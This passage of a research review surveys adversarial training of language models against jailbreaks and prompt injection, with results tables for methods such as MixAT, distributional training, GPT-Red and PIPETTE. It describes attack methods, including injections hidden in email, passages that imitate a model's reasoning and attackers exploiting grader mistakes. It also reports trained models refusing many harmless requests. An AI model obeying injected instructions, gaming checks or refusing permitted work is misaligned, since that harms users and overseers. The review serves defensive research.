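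| Training | Persuasive rewrites | PAIR | Gradient suffix | Any attack | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0 | 67.5 | 47.5 | 90.0 | 98.0 |
| Embeddings only | 30.0 | 70.0 | 7.5 | 82.5 | 48.4 |
| Rewrites only | 2.5 | 22.5 | 52.5 | 70.0 | 84.4 |
| Both, in separate batches | 10.0 | 25.0 | 20.0 | 37.5 | 32.8 |
| Perturbed rewrites (MixAT) | 0.0 | 2.5 | 22.5 | 25.0 | 40.0 |

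Training on perturbed embeddings alone did not help against PAIR, and training on rewrites alone did not help against gradient suffixes. Combining the two worked much better, and perturbing the rewrites worked better than alternating between the methods. With only 40 requests, though, the difference between 37.5% and 25% is five requests.

Dékány and colleagues also found that the attacks have to be updated as the model changes during training. When they generated all the adversarial examples on the original model before training, the any-attack rate on Llama3-8B rose from 25% to 52.5%. Adding suffix attacks to a tenth of the training examples lowered the rate to 15%, but increased training time on one chip from 1 hour 40 minutes to nearly 13 hours.

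All of these methods average the loss over the examples, so a few bad failures can have little effect on the average when most cases are easy. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) keeps the same attacks but gives the hardest examples more weight. Its method weights an example with loss L in proportion to exp(L/τ), where τ is a number adjusted during training. If four examples have losses of 1, 1, 1 and 5, an ordinary average gives the hardest one 25% of the weight. This method gives it about 48% when τ = 4 and about 95% when τ = 1.

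For one form of embedding training on Mistral-7B, this lowered the average success rate of four types of attack from 44% to 21%. The gains were smaller where the original training had left fewer failures. One version of Llama-3-8B had an attack success rate of zero, but it answered only 65% of 40 simple, harmless queries.

### A proof for a simpler model

The experiments don't explain why training on vectors that match no text should protect against adversarial text. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, prove a result for a much simpler model, a linear transformer, which omits the usual nonlinear step in attention. Each prompt contains N solved examples followed by an unsolved one. An example pairs an input x with an answer y = wᵀx, where the hidden vector w changes from prompt to prompt. The model must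 infer the last answer from the solved examples, a task called in-context linear regression.

The model multiplies each x by an embedding matrix W before using it. During training, an attacker adds a vector of length up to ε to each embedded example Wx. During testing, the attacker instead changes the raw inputs x of the last M examples by up to ρ, which stands in for a jailbreak suffix. Fu and Wang prove that the expected squared error under the test attack is at most

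$$\mathcal{O}\!\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\,\sum_i\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\varepsilon^4}\right)+\mathcal{O}(1)$$

The σᵢ are the singular values of W, which measure how much W stretches vectors in different directions, and σ_min is the smallest. The symbol 𝒪 hides constant factors. Because ε appears only in the denominator, larger perturbations in training lower the bound on the error from attacks on the raw input. If σ_min is 1 and W stays the same, raising ε from 0 to 1 halves the first term, and raising it from 0 to 2 divides it by 17.

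A change of length ρ in x moves Wx by at most ρ times the largest singular value of W. Training against all embedding changes up to that length therefore also covers the change in x. This argument doesn't carry over to words, because an attacker can't move a word by a small distance. The proof also assumes a special starting state for the parameters and an embedding with no more dimensions than the input. It analyses a simpler loss that is never smaller than the real one, and it concerns errors in regression, which are very different from harmful answers.

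The formula for the trained model suggests why the second term of the bound doesn't shrink as ε grows. With one-dimensional inputs of variance 1 and many examples, the model's prediction is roughly the right answer multiplied by σ²/(σ² + ε²). At ε = σ, it predicts half the right value. As ε grows further with W fixed, the prediction approaches zero whatever the prompt, so in this theory a model can become robust by ignoring its input, much like the linear model of Altinisik and colleagues.

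Fu and Wang used the bound to design a penalty that keeps the singular values close together, but their results only weakly support the theory. On Vicuna-7B, the penalised version scored 65% in a comparison of answer quality against an older model, while ordinary embedding training scored 37%. Suffix attacks succeeded slightly more often against the penalised version (16.4% versus 12.6%). Fu and Wang also reduced the weight on the safety terms from 0.5 to 0.1, and that change alone could explain the better answers. On Llama-3.1-8B, the score fell from 46% to 30% with the penalty, and making the penalty five times stronger had no consistent effect.

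Real models also remain easy to attack through their embeddings. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) ran 500-step embedding attacks and found that, without extra restrictions, they essentially always succeeded against every defence it tested. The altered vectors had nearly the same length and direction as the originals. Such an attack requires access to the model's internals, so someone typing into a chat window can't carry it out. But its success shows that the short search used in training leaves many harmful points close to the prompt, so protection against text attacks can't depend on removing them all.

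### Sampling prompts that people might write

Some successful jailbreaks involve no optimisation. A model may refuse a request in English but answer it when it is translated into a less common language or rephrased in the past tense. Hu and colleagues argue that adversarial training misses these jailbreaks because it has two sources of error. One is poor local search, when the attack fails to find the worst perturbation δ around a training prompt. The other is poor coverage, when the training prompts don't represent the range of prompts that would naturally lead to a harmful answer. Most earlier work improved only the search.

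Their method, Distributional Adversarial Training, uses a diffusion language model to improve coverage. An ordinary language model writes from left to right, so it predicts an answer from a prompt. A diffusion language model learns to fill in missing text anywhere, so it can also take a fixed answer and fill in a prompt that might have come before it. Training data for Llama3-8B came from this procedure:

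1. Take an answer that begins to comply with a harmful request.
2. Have LLaDA, an open diffusion model, sample 1,000 prompts that could precede it.
3. Run each prompt on the model under training, and have a judge model score how harmful the response is.
4. Keep the 16 most effective prompts.

This gave 1,600 prompts in all. The model then trained on them with embedding perturbations:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{y}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{diff}}(x\mid y)}\Big[\max_{\delta}\big(\log p_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)-\log p_\theta(y_{\text{ref}}\mid x+\delta)\big)\Big]+\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

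In this formula, y is the harmful answer, y_ref is the refusal and p_diff is the diffusion model. The last term penalizes departures from the original model on ordinary prompts. The researchers set no practical limit on the length of δ and relied on the number of steps (20 for Llama3-8B) to keep it small.

The paper also proves that if the loss never exceeds M in absolute value, the average worst-case loss on the diffusion model's prompts differs from that on natural prompts by at most 2Mη. η is the average total variation distance between the two prompt distributions, which ranges from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they never overlap. However, the paper doesn't measure η, and the bound is uninformative when η is near 1. The theorem also assumes prompts drawn directly from the diffusion model, while the training used only the most effective 16 in every 1,000.

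The main test used 100 harmful behaviours from JailbreakBench; the training data drew on a different collection. The attack columns show the percentage of behaviours for which at least one attempt succeeded. "Scrambling" makes 1,000 randomly garbled versions of each prompt, and "repeated asking" samples 1,000 answers to the original prompt. "Sampled prompts" come from a diffusion model. The last column again shows the percentage of XSTest requests answered.

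| Llama3-8B | Gradient suffix | PAIR | Scrambling | Repeated asking | Sampled prompts | Any attack | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39 | 30 | 99 | 33 | 98 | 100 | 66.0 |
| Embedding training | 4 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 88 | 88 | 46.4 |
| Inner-layer training | 9 | 15 | 0 | 1 | 94 | 94 | 44.4 |
| Circuit breakers | 3 | 9 | 56 | 13 | 92 | 94 | 67.2 |
| MixAT with suffixes | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 77 | 77 | 45.6 |
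| Diffusion prompts, no perturbation | 20 | 13 | 88 | 4 | 23 | 88 | 53.6 |
| Distributional training | 8 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 32 | 36 | 46.4 |

Circuit breakers are a method that disrupts the internal representations behind harmful answers. Their high score in the last column isn't comparable with the others, because their training data included XSTest.

The suffix attack succeeded on only 4% of behaviours against the model trained on perturbed embeddings, but sampled prompts succeeded on 88%. MixAT with suffixes had an any-attack rate of 15% when Dékany and colleagues tested it without diffusion prompts, and 77% in this table. The two sets of tests also used different requests and judges, but in this table no attack other than the sampled prompts succeeded on more than 4% of behaviours. A low success rate over many attacks can therefore rise sharply when a tester adds one more.

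Distributional training lowered the any-attack rate to 36%. On Qwen2.5-14B, a larger open model, the rate was 18%, compared with 75% for MixAT and 93% for embedding training. Both parts of the method were necessary. Training on the diffusion prompts without perturbing them reduced the success of sampled prompts to 23%, but scrambling still worked on 88% of behaviours.

More varied prompts also helped. As the number of training prompts per behaviour rose from 1 to 16, the share of behaviours on which Llama3-8B resisted sampled prompts rose from 46% to 78%. The effectiveness of the training prompts mattered as well as their number. The 78% came from training on the 16 most effective prompts out of each 1,000. At the same level of compliance, a model trained on the 16 least effective resisted on only 39% of behaviours, which was worse than training on a single effective prompt per behaviour.

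The comparison favours the new method because the sampled prompts in the test come from the same diffusion technique as those in its training data, so they are not a held-out attack for this model. On the other four attacks, it does about as well as embedding training. The table also leaves out translated and past-tense requests, the examples that motivated the work. Diffusion prompts found on Llama3-8B worked on other models much more often than gradient suffixes did, which is some reason to expect the gain to extend further. They seem to exploit something the models have in common, but that is indirect evidence about what people would actually type.

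### How much of the robustness is refusal

Hu and colleagues found that distributional training reduced Llama3-8B's compliance with harmless requests from 66% to 46%, or from about 165 to 116 requests out of 250. Dékány and colleagues found a larger fall for MixAT, from 98% to 40%. The two teams must have run or scored the test differently, because their figures for the original model are so far apart, so only the falls within each study are comparable. In Dékány and colleagues' results, training on rewrites alone reduced compliance far less than training on embedding perturbations alone, so the perturbations probably cause most of the extra refusals.

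Standard tests of ability can miss this damage completely. Llama3-8B's MMLU score hardly changed after distributional training. Xhonneux and colleagues point out that such tests usually leave out chat formatting, and a model may refuse much more readily when that formatting is present. Results also depend on which harmless requests are used. Sheshadri and colleagues reported 99.8% compliance for their Llama3-8B model on requests written by GPT-4, but Dékány and colleagues measured 63.6% on XSTest for the version that Sheshadri's team released.

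Some of these refusals depend on how a request is phrased. Harmful requests in the training data tend to be commands such as "Tell me" or "Give instructions". Xhonneux and colleagues noticed that the R2D2 model refused to tell a story when given a command, but agreed when asked "Could you please tell me a story?" It also explained how to build a bomb when asked politely. Their own models were sensitive to phrasing too, though they refused far fewer harmless requests. A model that has learned to refuse commands will look robust on any test that consists of commands.

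However, Llama3-8B must be reacting to something in the prompts, whether the harm itself or words and topics that often accompany it, because indiscriminate refusal can't explain the results. The model lost about 30% of the harmless answers it used to give. If it had started refusing a random 30% of all prompts, and ten of the 1,000 scrambled versions of a request would otherwise have worked, the chance of refusing all ten would be 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million. Yet scrambling went from succeeding on 99% of behaviours to none.

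Comparing models with equal compliance separates these effects better. Llama3-8B answered 46.4% of the harmless requests after either embedding training or distributional training, but sampled prompts succeeded on 88% of behaviours after embedding training and 32% after distributional training. Extra refusal of harmless requests can't account for that difference. Hu and colleagues also tried settings that kept compliance close to the original model's, and found that the resulting models were about as robust to sampled prompts as those trained with earlier methods. Those earlier methods failed on at least 77% of behaviours in the main table, so most of the new protection seems to disappear if the model has to stay as helpful as the original.

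## Using trained attacker models and widening the range of failures they find

Hu and colleagues used a diffusion model to write prompts, but the model is not trained on which prompts succeed, so a developer has to sample a thousand to keep sixteen. A developer can instead use reinforcement learning to train a language model as the attacker. The model writes many attacks, a program scores them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Redwood Research tried this in 2022 and failed, but it has since become a common way to produce training data in bulk.

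Much of the recent work concerns *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in data that a model reads while doing a task. Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise the day's email, and one message contains an instruction to send the user's files to a stranger. The model receives the request and the email as one stream of text, and may follow the instructions in both. This is called indirect injection. In direct injection, the user tries to override the developer's rules.

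These changes are far larger than a typo or a synonym. The attacker can insert a whole passage about anything, but only where an outsider could plausibly put text, such as an email, a web page or a shared file. The right output stays the same, because the assistant should finish the user's task as if the passage were not there. Refusing the task is therefore a failure, unlike with a jailbreak, where the user's own request is harmful.

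### Rewarding successful attacks

Yin, Geng and colleagues express the attacker's goal as a formula in *PISmith* (2026):

$$\max_{\phi}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,g)}\;\mathbb{E}_{p\sim\pi_\phi(\cdot\mid x,g)}\big[\,r\big(M(x\oplus p),\,g\big)\big]$$

Here x is a user's task and its data, and g is the attacker's goal. The attacker model π_φ writes a passage p, and x⊕p is the task with p inserted. M is the target model, and the reward r is 1 if its response achieves g and 0 otherwise. The attacker needs only the target's responses, not its gradients, and what it learns on one task can help on another.

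A program has to decide whether each attack worked. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an early study of trained attacker models, points out that no single grader covers all the goals an injection might serve. Later systems often give each task its own check, such as whether the assistant transferred money to a certain account.

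A common training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the attacker write K passages for the same task and compares their rewards:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

r̄ is the group's average reward and σ_r its standard deviation. Training makes passages with a positive Aᵢ more likely and the others less likely. If one passage in ten works, the average is 0.1 and the standard deviation 0.3, so the success gets a value of 3 and each failure about −0.33. If none works, every value is zero and the attacker learns nothing from the group. When each passage has a 1% chance of success, about 90% of groups of ten are wasted in this way.

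Trained attackers can find failures that ready-made attacks miss. In *Learning to Inject* (2026), a trained attacker succeeded in 21.88% of attacks on a 70-billion-parameter model trained to resist injections, while attacks built from fixed templates all failed.

But rare successes also make attackers repetitive. The first passages that happen to work get all the reinforcement, so later ones resemble them and the attacker becomes less likely to find other kinds. Yin and colleagues add a bonus for varied word choice when variety falls too low, and give rare successes up to five times their usual weight. RL-Hammer, a method from 2025, instead trains the attacker against both an undefended model and a defended one, so that some attacks succeed early.

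### Training the attacker and the defender together

Training an attacker model against a fixed target doesn't push it to give up a strategy that works. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) studied this problem for jailbreaks in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*. They trained an attacker to rewrite harmful requests on many subjects, and after training, 86.3% of its attacks used the same one of 35 listed tactics. Many of the rewritten requests were about disinformation campaigns, whatever the original subject.

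Their alternative is *online self-play*, in which the attacker and the defender keep training against each other's latest version. One model plays both roles, rewriting a request as the attacker and then answering it as the defender. A separate judge model scores the result. The defender gains when its answer is harmless and loses when it is harmful, and the attacker receives the opposite score. Half of the original requests are harmless ones that resemble harmful ones. The attacker wins if the defender refuses one of these, which penalizes refusing everything. The attacker also earns a reward for keeping the request's original intent, whether harmful or harmless.

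With self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30% of the attacks. The resulting defender was also more robust than one trained on a fixed set of attacks. Qwen2.5-14B gave harmful answers to 74.2% of the disguised harmful requests in one benchmark before training, 50.5% after training on fixed attacks and 37.2% after self-play. The original requests for self-play came from the same dataset as this benchmark, so the test is fairly similar to the training.

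Results against *adaptive attacks*, which adjust to the defended model's responses, were mixed. PAIR's success rate against Qwen2.5-14B fell from 21.8% to 10.8%. X-Teaming, which spreads an attack over several turns of conversation, fell only from 76% to 66%. The smaller improvement against X-Teaming may be because each training game had only one request and one answer.

The defender's compliance with harmless requests barely changed (95.6% before and 96.3% after). For comparison, Liu and colleagues tested a Llama 3.1 8B model trained with Sheshadri and colleagues' inner-layer method. That model answered only 0.4% of the harmless requests, while the original model answered 92.4%.

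The paper also proves that if self-play reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, no prompt produces a negative score for the defender. The proof assumes that the judge gives unsafe answers a negative score and refusals a score of zero. The defender can always get zero by refusing everything, so its average score at equilibrium is at least zero. If some prompt still produced a negative score, the attacker could use it every time and push the average below zero, which contradicts the equilibrium.

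The proof doesn't show that training reaches an equilibrium, and a model that still fails against two thirds of multi-turn attacks clearly hasn't reached one. "Safe" also means only that the judge considers it safe. Training the attacker and the defender together is also hard in practice. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Attack and Defend* that it requires improving several properties of both models at once.

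### GPT-Red

OpenAI has applied self-play on a much larger scale. GPT-Red, which it announced in July 2026 and keeps for internal use, is an attacker that started from GPT-5.5. According to Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, its training used about as much computation as the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's recent production models. Each round works as follows:

1. A program picks an ordinary task, a defender model, a place where an outsider could insert text, and a goal for the attacker, such as sending private data to an outside server.
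2. GPT-Red drafts a passage, tries it on the defender, reads the response and revises the draft, within a limited number of tries.
3. It submits a final passage. Automatic checks give a reward of zero to any passage that breaks the rules, for example by changing the format of a tool's output.
4. The defender carries on with its task after reading the passage.
5. GPT-Red earns a reward if the defender carries out the hidden goal. The defender earns one if it ignores the passage and completes the user's task.
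6. Both models train on the result.

Under these rules, a defender that stops as soon as it sees something suspicious earns nothing.

The checks can be wrong, and attackers learn to exploit their mistakes. In one exercise, the defender had to avoid emojis, symbols and pictograms. An attacker learned to request an answer in Chinese, because the checker counted the characters as a violation. Wallace and colleagues describe exploiting such edge cases as a common trick. As with synonym swaps that change the right label, the defender loses its reward for a reasonable answer.

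In early experiments with one defender, attackers often settled on a narrow set of strategies, so OpenAI used many defenders with different weaknesses. In a test with nine frozen defenders, the attacks that worked on one didn't always work on the others, which suggests that the attacker was adapting to each model. In smaller experiments, defenders became more robust when their attacker was also learning than when it stayed fixed, even if the fixed attacker could test its drafts.

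GPT-5.6, the production model that OpenAI wanted to protect, did not take part in this game. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), the company finished training the attacker and then used it to generate injections for GPT-5.6's training. Earlier versions of the attacker had helped train earlier models, so the rounds of attack and retraining took place partly across product releases.

### Familiar and unfamiliar attacks on GPT-5.6

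GPT-Red was a strong attacker even on tasks outside its training. When OpenAI reran scenarios from a 2025 public competition with GPT-5.1 as the defender, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of them, compared with 13% for human testers. Part of this gap exists because GPT-Red could test drafts on the defender. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, roughly matched the humans when it wrote a single attack and did much better when it could also test drafts. Wallace and colleagues caution that humans may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not consider.

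An early version of GPT-Red also found a new class of attack, in which the inserted passage imitates the model's private reasoning. The model then treats the planted conclusions as its own. These attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, the released version of GPT-5.6. OpenAI had identified the class before it trained GPT-5.6, so the improvement is only weak evidence of how well the model would resist a class that hasn't been discovered yet.

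The tests of GPT-5.6 differ in how far they depart from its training.

| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | What was new | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Direct injections by GPT-Red | The tasks | 0.05% of attempts |
| GPT-Red in the competition scenarios | The scenarios and goals | Below 4% of attempts |
| GPT-Red's strongest attacks, and attacks on unfamiliar datasets and coding tasks | The strength of the attacks or the kind of task | 11% to nearly 50%, depending on the test |
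| Human attacks saved from the competition | The attacks' authors | None, after correction of one grading error |

The 0.05% figure is the average success rate per attempt, or one success in 2,000. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, an attacker who made 1,000 of them would have a 39% chance of succeeding at least once.

The third row is much less reassuring. For some of these tests, OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. The Next Web's *OpenAI built an AI super-hacker to break its own models* reports that fewer than 23% of GPT-Red's strongest attacks worked on GPT-5.6, compared with more than 90% on an older GPT-5 model.

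GPT-Red produced both the training data and the attacks in the first three rows, so those tests would miss any kind of attack that it left out of both. The human-written attacks avoid this problem, but they predate GPT-5.6, so their writers couldn't adapt them to it. GPT-Red also had less training on images, conversations with several turns, and jailbreaks. OpenAI states that GPT-5.6's ordinary abilities were unaffected and that the company also checked for unnecessary refusals.

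### When a more successful attacker gives a weaker defender

In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the number of tasks an attacker can break is a good way to judge it. They ran RL-Hammer and PISmith on the same 560 training tasks, each pairing a user's request with an attacker's goal, and used the successful attacks to train defenders.

Against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the training tasks and RL-Hammer on 33.39%. PISmith also collected more successful passages (7,132 versus 4,282). The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B separately on each collection, and tested each version on 40 new tasks with three attacks not used in training. One attack used fixed passages that imitate chat formatting. The other two searched adaptively, with about 250 tries per task, one using a branching tree of rewrites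 and the other a genetic algorithm.

The most effective of the three attacks broke 47.5% of the tasks for the defender trained on PISmith's data, but only 27.5% for the one trained on RL-Hammer's. PISmith had found more successful attacks, yet its data produced the weaker defender. This happened in three of the four settings, which combined two models with two training methods. However, each task counts for 2.5 percentage points, so the gap in the first setting is eight tasks, and the other gaps are only one or two. A higher success rate therefore doesn't guarantee a better defender, but the experiment is weak evidence that PISmith's data is generally worse.

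He and colleagues suggest that the attackers were reusing a few strategies. For example, an attacker might learn to claim that the user's task is already finished, then apply this claim to hundreds of tasks with different wording each time. Training on those passages may teach the defender to resist that one claim but leave it vulnerable to passages that present the attacker's goal as part of the planned work.

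The existing incentives for variety don't prevent this, because they reward differences in wording. RL-Hammer's attacker could reportedly satisfy such incentives by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. PISmith's bonus for varied wording shrinks once enough attacks succeed, which is when an attacker might start relying on one strategy. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* describes a similar problem in older automated attackers, which often repeated known strategies or produced new ones that didn't work.

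### A reward for unexplained strategies

PIPETTE's remedy is to reward an attack for using a strategy that earlier successes don't explain. A language model first describes how each successful passage redirects the target, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. Another model turns each description into a vector. These vectors form the columns of a matrix X, and the method looks for a small set of components that can rebuild them:

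$$\min_{D,\Gamma}\;\tfrac12\lVert X-D\Gamma\rVert_F^2+\alpha\lVert\Gamma\rVert_1$$

D is the dictionary, and each of its 32 columns represents one component of a strategy. Γ gives the amount of each component that a description uses. The first term measures the error in rebuilding the descriptions, and the second encourages each description to use only a few components. For example, a passage that claims the task is finished and then lists the attacker's goal as the next item of work would use two components.

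For each new attack, the method finds the dictionary components that best match its description. A grader model then rates from 1 to 5 how fully they explain the attack, and the method rescales the rating to an explainability score, ES, between 0 and 1. The extra reward is

$$r_{\text{cov}}=s\,(1-\mathrm{ES})$$

where s is 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails. A successful attack that the dictionary explains fully earns nothing extra, while one with an ES of 0.25 earns 0.75. A failed attack earns nothing, however strange it is, so the attacker can't collect the reward by writing nonsense.

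This reward is still useful when every attack works. If all six passages in a group succeed, the ordinary success reward is the same for all of them, so each gets an advantage of zero. But if five of them have an ES of 1 and the sixth has an ES of 0.25, the extra reward gives the sixth an advantage of about 2.2 and each of the others about −0.4, so training favours the sixth passage's new strategy.

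The program rebuilds the dictionary every 25 training steps. It adds attacks that the previous dictionary explained poorly and keeps the earlier records, so the attacker doesn't benefit from returning to an old strategy.

The table gives the share of training tasks that each attacker broke at least once, then each defender's worst result over the three new attacks. "Imitation" means training on recorded actions from runs without an attack.

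| | RL-Hammer | PISmith | PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tasks broken, Qwen3-4B | 33.39% | 68.75% | 70.54% |
| Qwen3-4B defender, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B defender, imitation | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Training tasks broken, Llama-3.1-8B | 25.18% | 27.32% | 41.07% |
| Llama-3.1-8B defender, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B defender, imitation | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

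The defender trained on PIPETTE's data was the most robust in every setting. The reward may not be the only reason, because PIPETTE also sampled more tasks. In 250 steps, it drew 3,000 tasks, with fewer attempts at each, while RL-Hammer and PISmith drew 1,000 each. Sampling more tasks could by itself have widened the range of attacks.

He and colleagues also tested the diagnosis more directly by building dictionaries from each attacker's successes and measuring how well these explained the unseen chat-imitation attacks. For Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.20, PISmith's stalled or fell after the first two updates, and PIPETTE's reached about 0.60. These results fit the idea that the older attackers kept reusing similar strategies, but nobody has checked the grader's ratings against human judgements. He and colleagues do not claim that narrow strategies are the only cause of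 the difference in robustness.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) uses the same kind of dictionary and some of the same example strategies, and it reports a smaller comparison. Over five phases, the success rate of a held-out attack rose from 20% to 25% without the reward and fell from 50% to 20% with it. The run with the reward started from a worse defender, so it had more room to improve.

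### Keeping the defender useful

The low attack success rates after imitation training are partly misleading, because a model that completes fewer tasks is also harder to hijack. Llama-3.1-8B completed 40.2% of 97 ordinary tasks before imitation training on RL-Hammer's data, but only 15.5% afterward.

The full PIPETTE method trains the defender differently. Before acting, the model checks whether the latest data contains instructions, and whether its planned action serves the user's request. It earns a reward for these checks, and another for completing the user's task without carrying out the attacker's goal. A reward for the whole task can't show which step went wrong, so the method also scores each token:

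$$\log\frac{p(\text{token}\mid\text{told to ignore the injection})}{p(\text{token}\mid\text{told to follow the injection})}$$

Both probabilities come from the model under training. If a token has a probability of 0.4 when the model is told to ignore the injection and 0.1 when it is told to follow it, the score is log 4, or about 1.4, and training makes that token more likely. The developer can give these extra instructions during training because the developer knows where each injection is, but the deployed model must handle injections without them.

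On PIPETTE's own attack data, this training raised the share of ordinary tasks that Qwen3-4B completed from 61.9%, before any adversarial training, to 65.0%. Reinforcement learning with only the whole-task reward lowered it to 59.8%. The next table gives the full method's results on three other models. Each cell shows the figures before and after training, and the attack columns show the percentage of 40 tasks that the attacks broke.

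| Model | Tree search | Genetic search | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.5 → 0.0 | 17.5 → 2.5 | 40.2 → 41.2 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 40.0 → 2.5 | 70.0 → 5.0 | 93.8 → 92.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 50.0 → 5.0 | 92.5 → 10.0 | 50.5 → 49.5 |

The changes in the last column amount to one task out of 97, so ordinary performance stayed about the same. Qwen3.6-27B's performance under attack fell more. It completed the user's task in 97.5% of cases before training, but afterward in only 87.5% under tree search and 90% under genetic search.

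The remaining success rates range from 0% to 10%, or at most four of the 40 tasks. He and colleagues chose these tasks because simpler attacks had already worked on them against the undefended Qwen3-4B. The tasks are therefore a demanding test for some models, but they aren't a suitable sample for estimating a general failure rate. The attacks also relied on a small language model, and they might succeed more often with a stronger one or a larger computing budget.

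PIPETTE went through the loop only once. It collected attacks on the original model and then trained the defender, so it couldn't find weaknesses that the training introduced. A second round might be difficult to start because, if almost every attack fails, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning again receives almost no reward.

### Are new attacks made of old parts?

The dictionary method comes from *Adversarial Déjà Vu* (Dabas, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), which proposes that new jailbreaks are mostly new combinations of techniques from earlier ones. If so, a developer could prepare for attacks that nobody has written yet.

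Dabas and colleagues drew their evidence from 32 papers on attacks, published over two years. An automated process extracted the techniques and compressed them into a dictionary. They found that a few earlier techniques could explain attacks left out of the dictionary, and that the explanations improved as the dictionary covered more techniques.

Dabas and colleagues' method, Adversarial Skill Compositional Training, therefore trains the model on varied combinations of techniques, whereas ordinary adversarial training uses individual known attacks. The number of possible combinations grows quickly with their size, from 496 pairs to 4,960 triples for a dictionary of 32 components, the size used in PIPETTE. They report that the training substantially improved robustness to unseen jailbreaks, including multi-turn ones, with few unnecessary refusals. They also found that covering more techniques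 mattered more than adding data.

The improving explanations are limited evidence for the hypothesis, because a larger dictionary offers more components to match, and its score could rise even for texts unrelated to the known attacks. Broad descriptions also make matching easier. Almost any attack could count as "misleading the model about its situation", but a developer couldn't build useful training data from that description. A fair test would also score harmless prompts, or use a dictionary of the same size built from unrelated texts. If those scores were nearly as high, the dictionary would not be capturing anything specific to attacks.

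The hypothesis would be doubtful if successful new attacks kept scoring low on a dictionary built only from older ones, even as that dictionary grew to cover many more techniques. GPT-Red's imitation of private reasoning would be a good test case. One could build the dictionary from attacks published before its discovery and ask human judges who don't know the hypothesis whether the old components explain how it works. To test the training claim, one could train a model on combinations of the old techniques and test it against the new attack. If it failed as often as a model trained on the same number of uncombined examples, the dictionary might still describe new attacks well, but it would be of little use for preventing them.

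## Testing against attacks left out of training

A developer can estimate how a model will handle new attacks by leaving some known attacks out of training and testing the model on them. The test is more informative when these attacks differ more from the ones used in training, but in many published tests they hardly differ.

### Withholding a whole type of change

Randomly setting aside some examples is the simplest way to make a test set, but the results can be misleading. In *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, Akhi (2026) trained a small language model to tell prompt injections from harmless prompts, using synthetic examples in 16 categories. The classifier was right 100% of the time on a randomly chosen tenth of the data, held out from training. But every kind of attack in that test also appeared in training, and 70% of the test prompts began with the same 50 characters as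 a training prompt.

For a harder test, Akhi left three kinds of attack out of training: instructions disguised by an encoding such as base64 or reversed text, instructions split into two pieces for the model to join, and attacks in languages other than English. The test also included familiar kinds of attack, with new wording and new documents. Accuracy fell to 75.5%. The classifier still caught every familiar injection placed inside or after a document, but only 18.2% of the encoded attacks.

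Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, found a similar problem with public data. The study combined 18 datasets containing 105,000 prompts and trained simple classifiers to detect malicious prompts from a language model's internal activations. Its main measure was AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen malicious prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. For Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was 0.996 when the training and test prompts came from the same datasets, but 0.912 when each dataset in turn was left out of training and used for testing. The share of pairs ranked wrongly rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Across four language models, the difference in AUC between the two kinds of test ranged from 0.080 to 0.165.

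Part of the reason is that most of the datasets contained only malicious prompts or only harmless ones. A classifier that recognises the formatting of a collection of office emails can label all of them harmless without learning anything about attacks. A separate classifier correctly identified a prompt's dataset 96.6% of the time. Datasets with both kinds of prompt had large gaps too, so this shortcut isn't the whole explanation.

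When a program generates the attacks, new prompts from that program are still instances of an attack the model was trained on. The diffusion-sampled prompts were therefore a weak test of Distributional Adversarial Training. A proper held-out test uses attacks that don't come from the generator used in training.

### What to compare the result with

Suppose a model gets 80% of inputs right under a held-out attack. That could be a success or a failure, depending on two other figures. One is the accuracy u of the same model before any adversarial training, and the other is the accuracy f of a model trained on all the attacks, including the one held out. If h is the accuracy of the model that never trained on the held-out attack, then

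$$\text{share of the gain kept}=\frac{h-u}{f-u}$$

With u = 40%, h = 80% and f = 100%, the model gets two thirds of the improvement that training on the attack itself would bring. If f were also 80%, the remaining failures would occur because the attack is hard to resist even after training on it. This fraction becomes unreliable when f and u are close together, because a few test examples can then change it greatly.

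Akhi made a partial comparison of this kind by adding 24 encoded and split attacks to the training data. Accuracy on the part of the test set used to measure the effect rose from 66.7% to 96.5%. Changing the size of the training set or the model made no comparable difference. So the classifier could learn these attacks but had lacked examples of them. But the prompts were synthetic and made from templates, so 24 of them probably represent the rest better than 24 real attacks would represent other real attacks.

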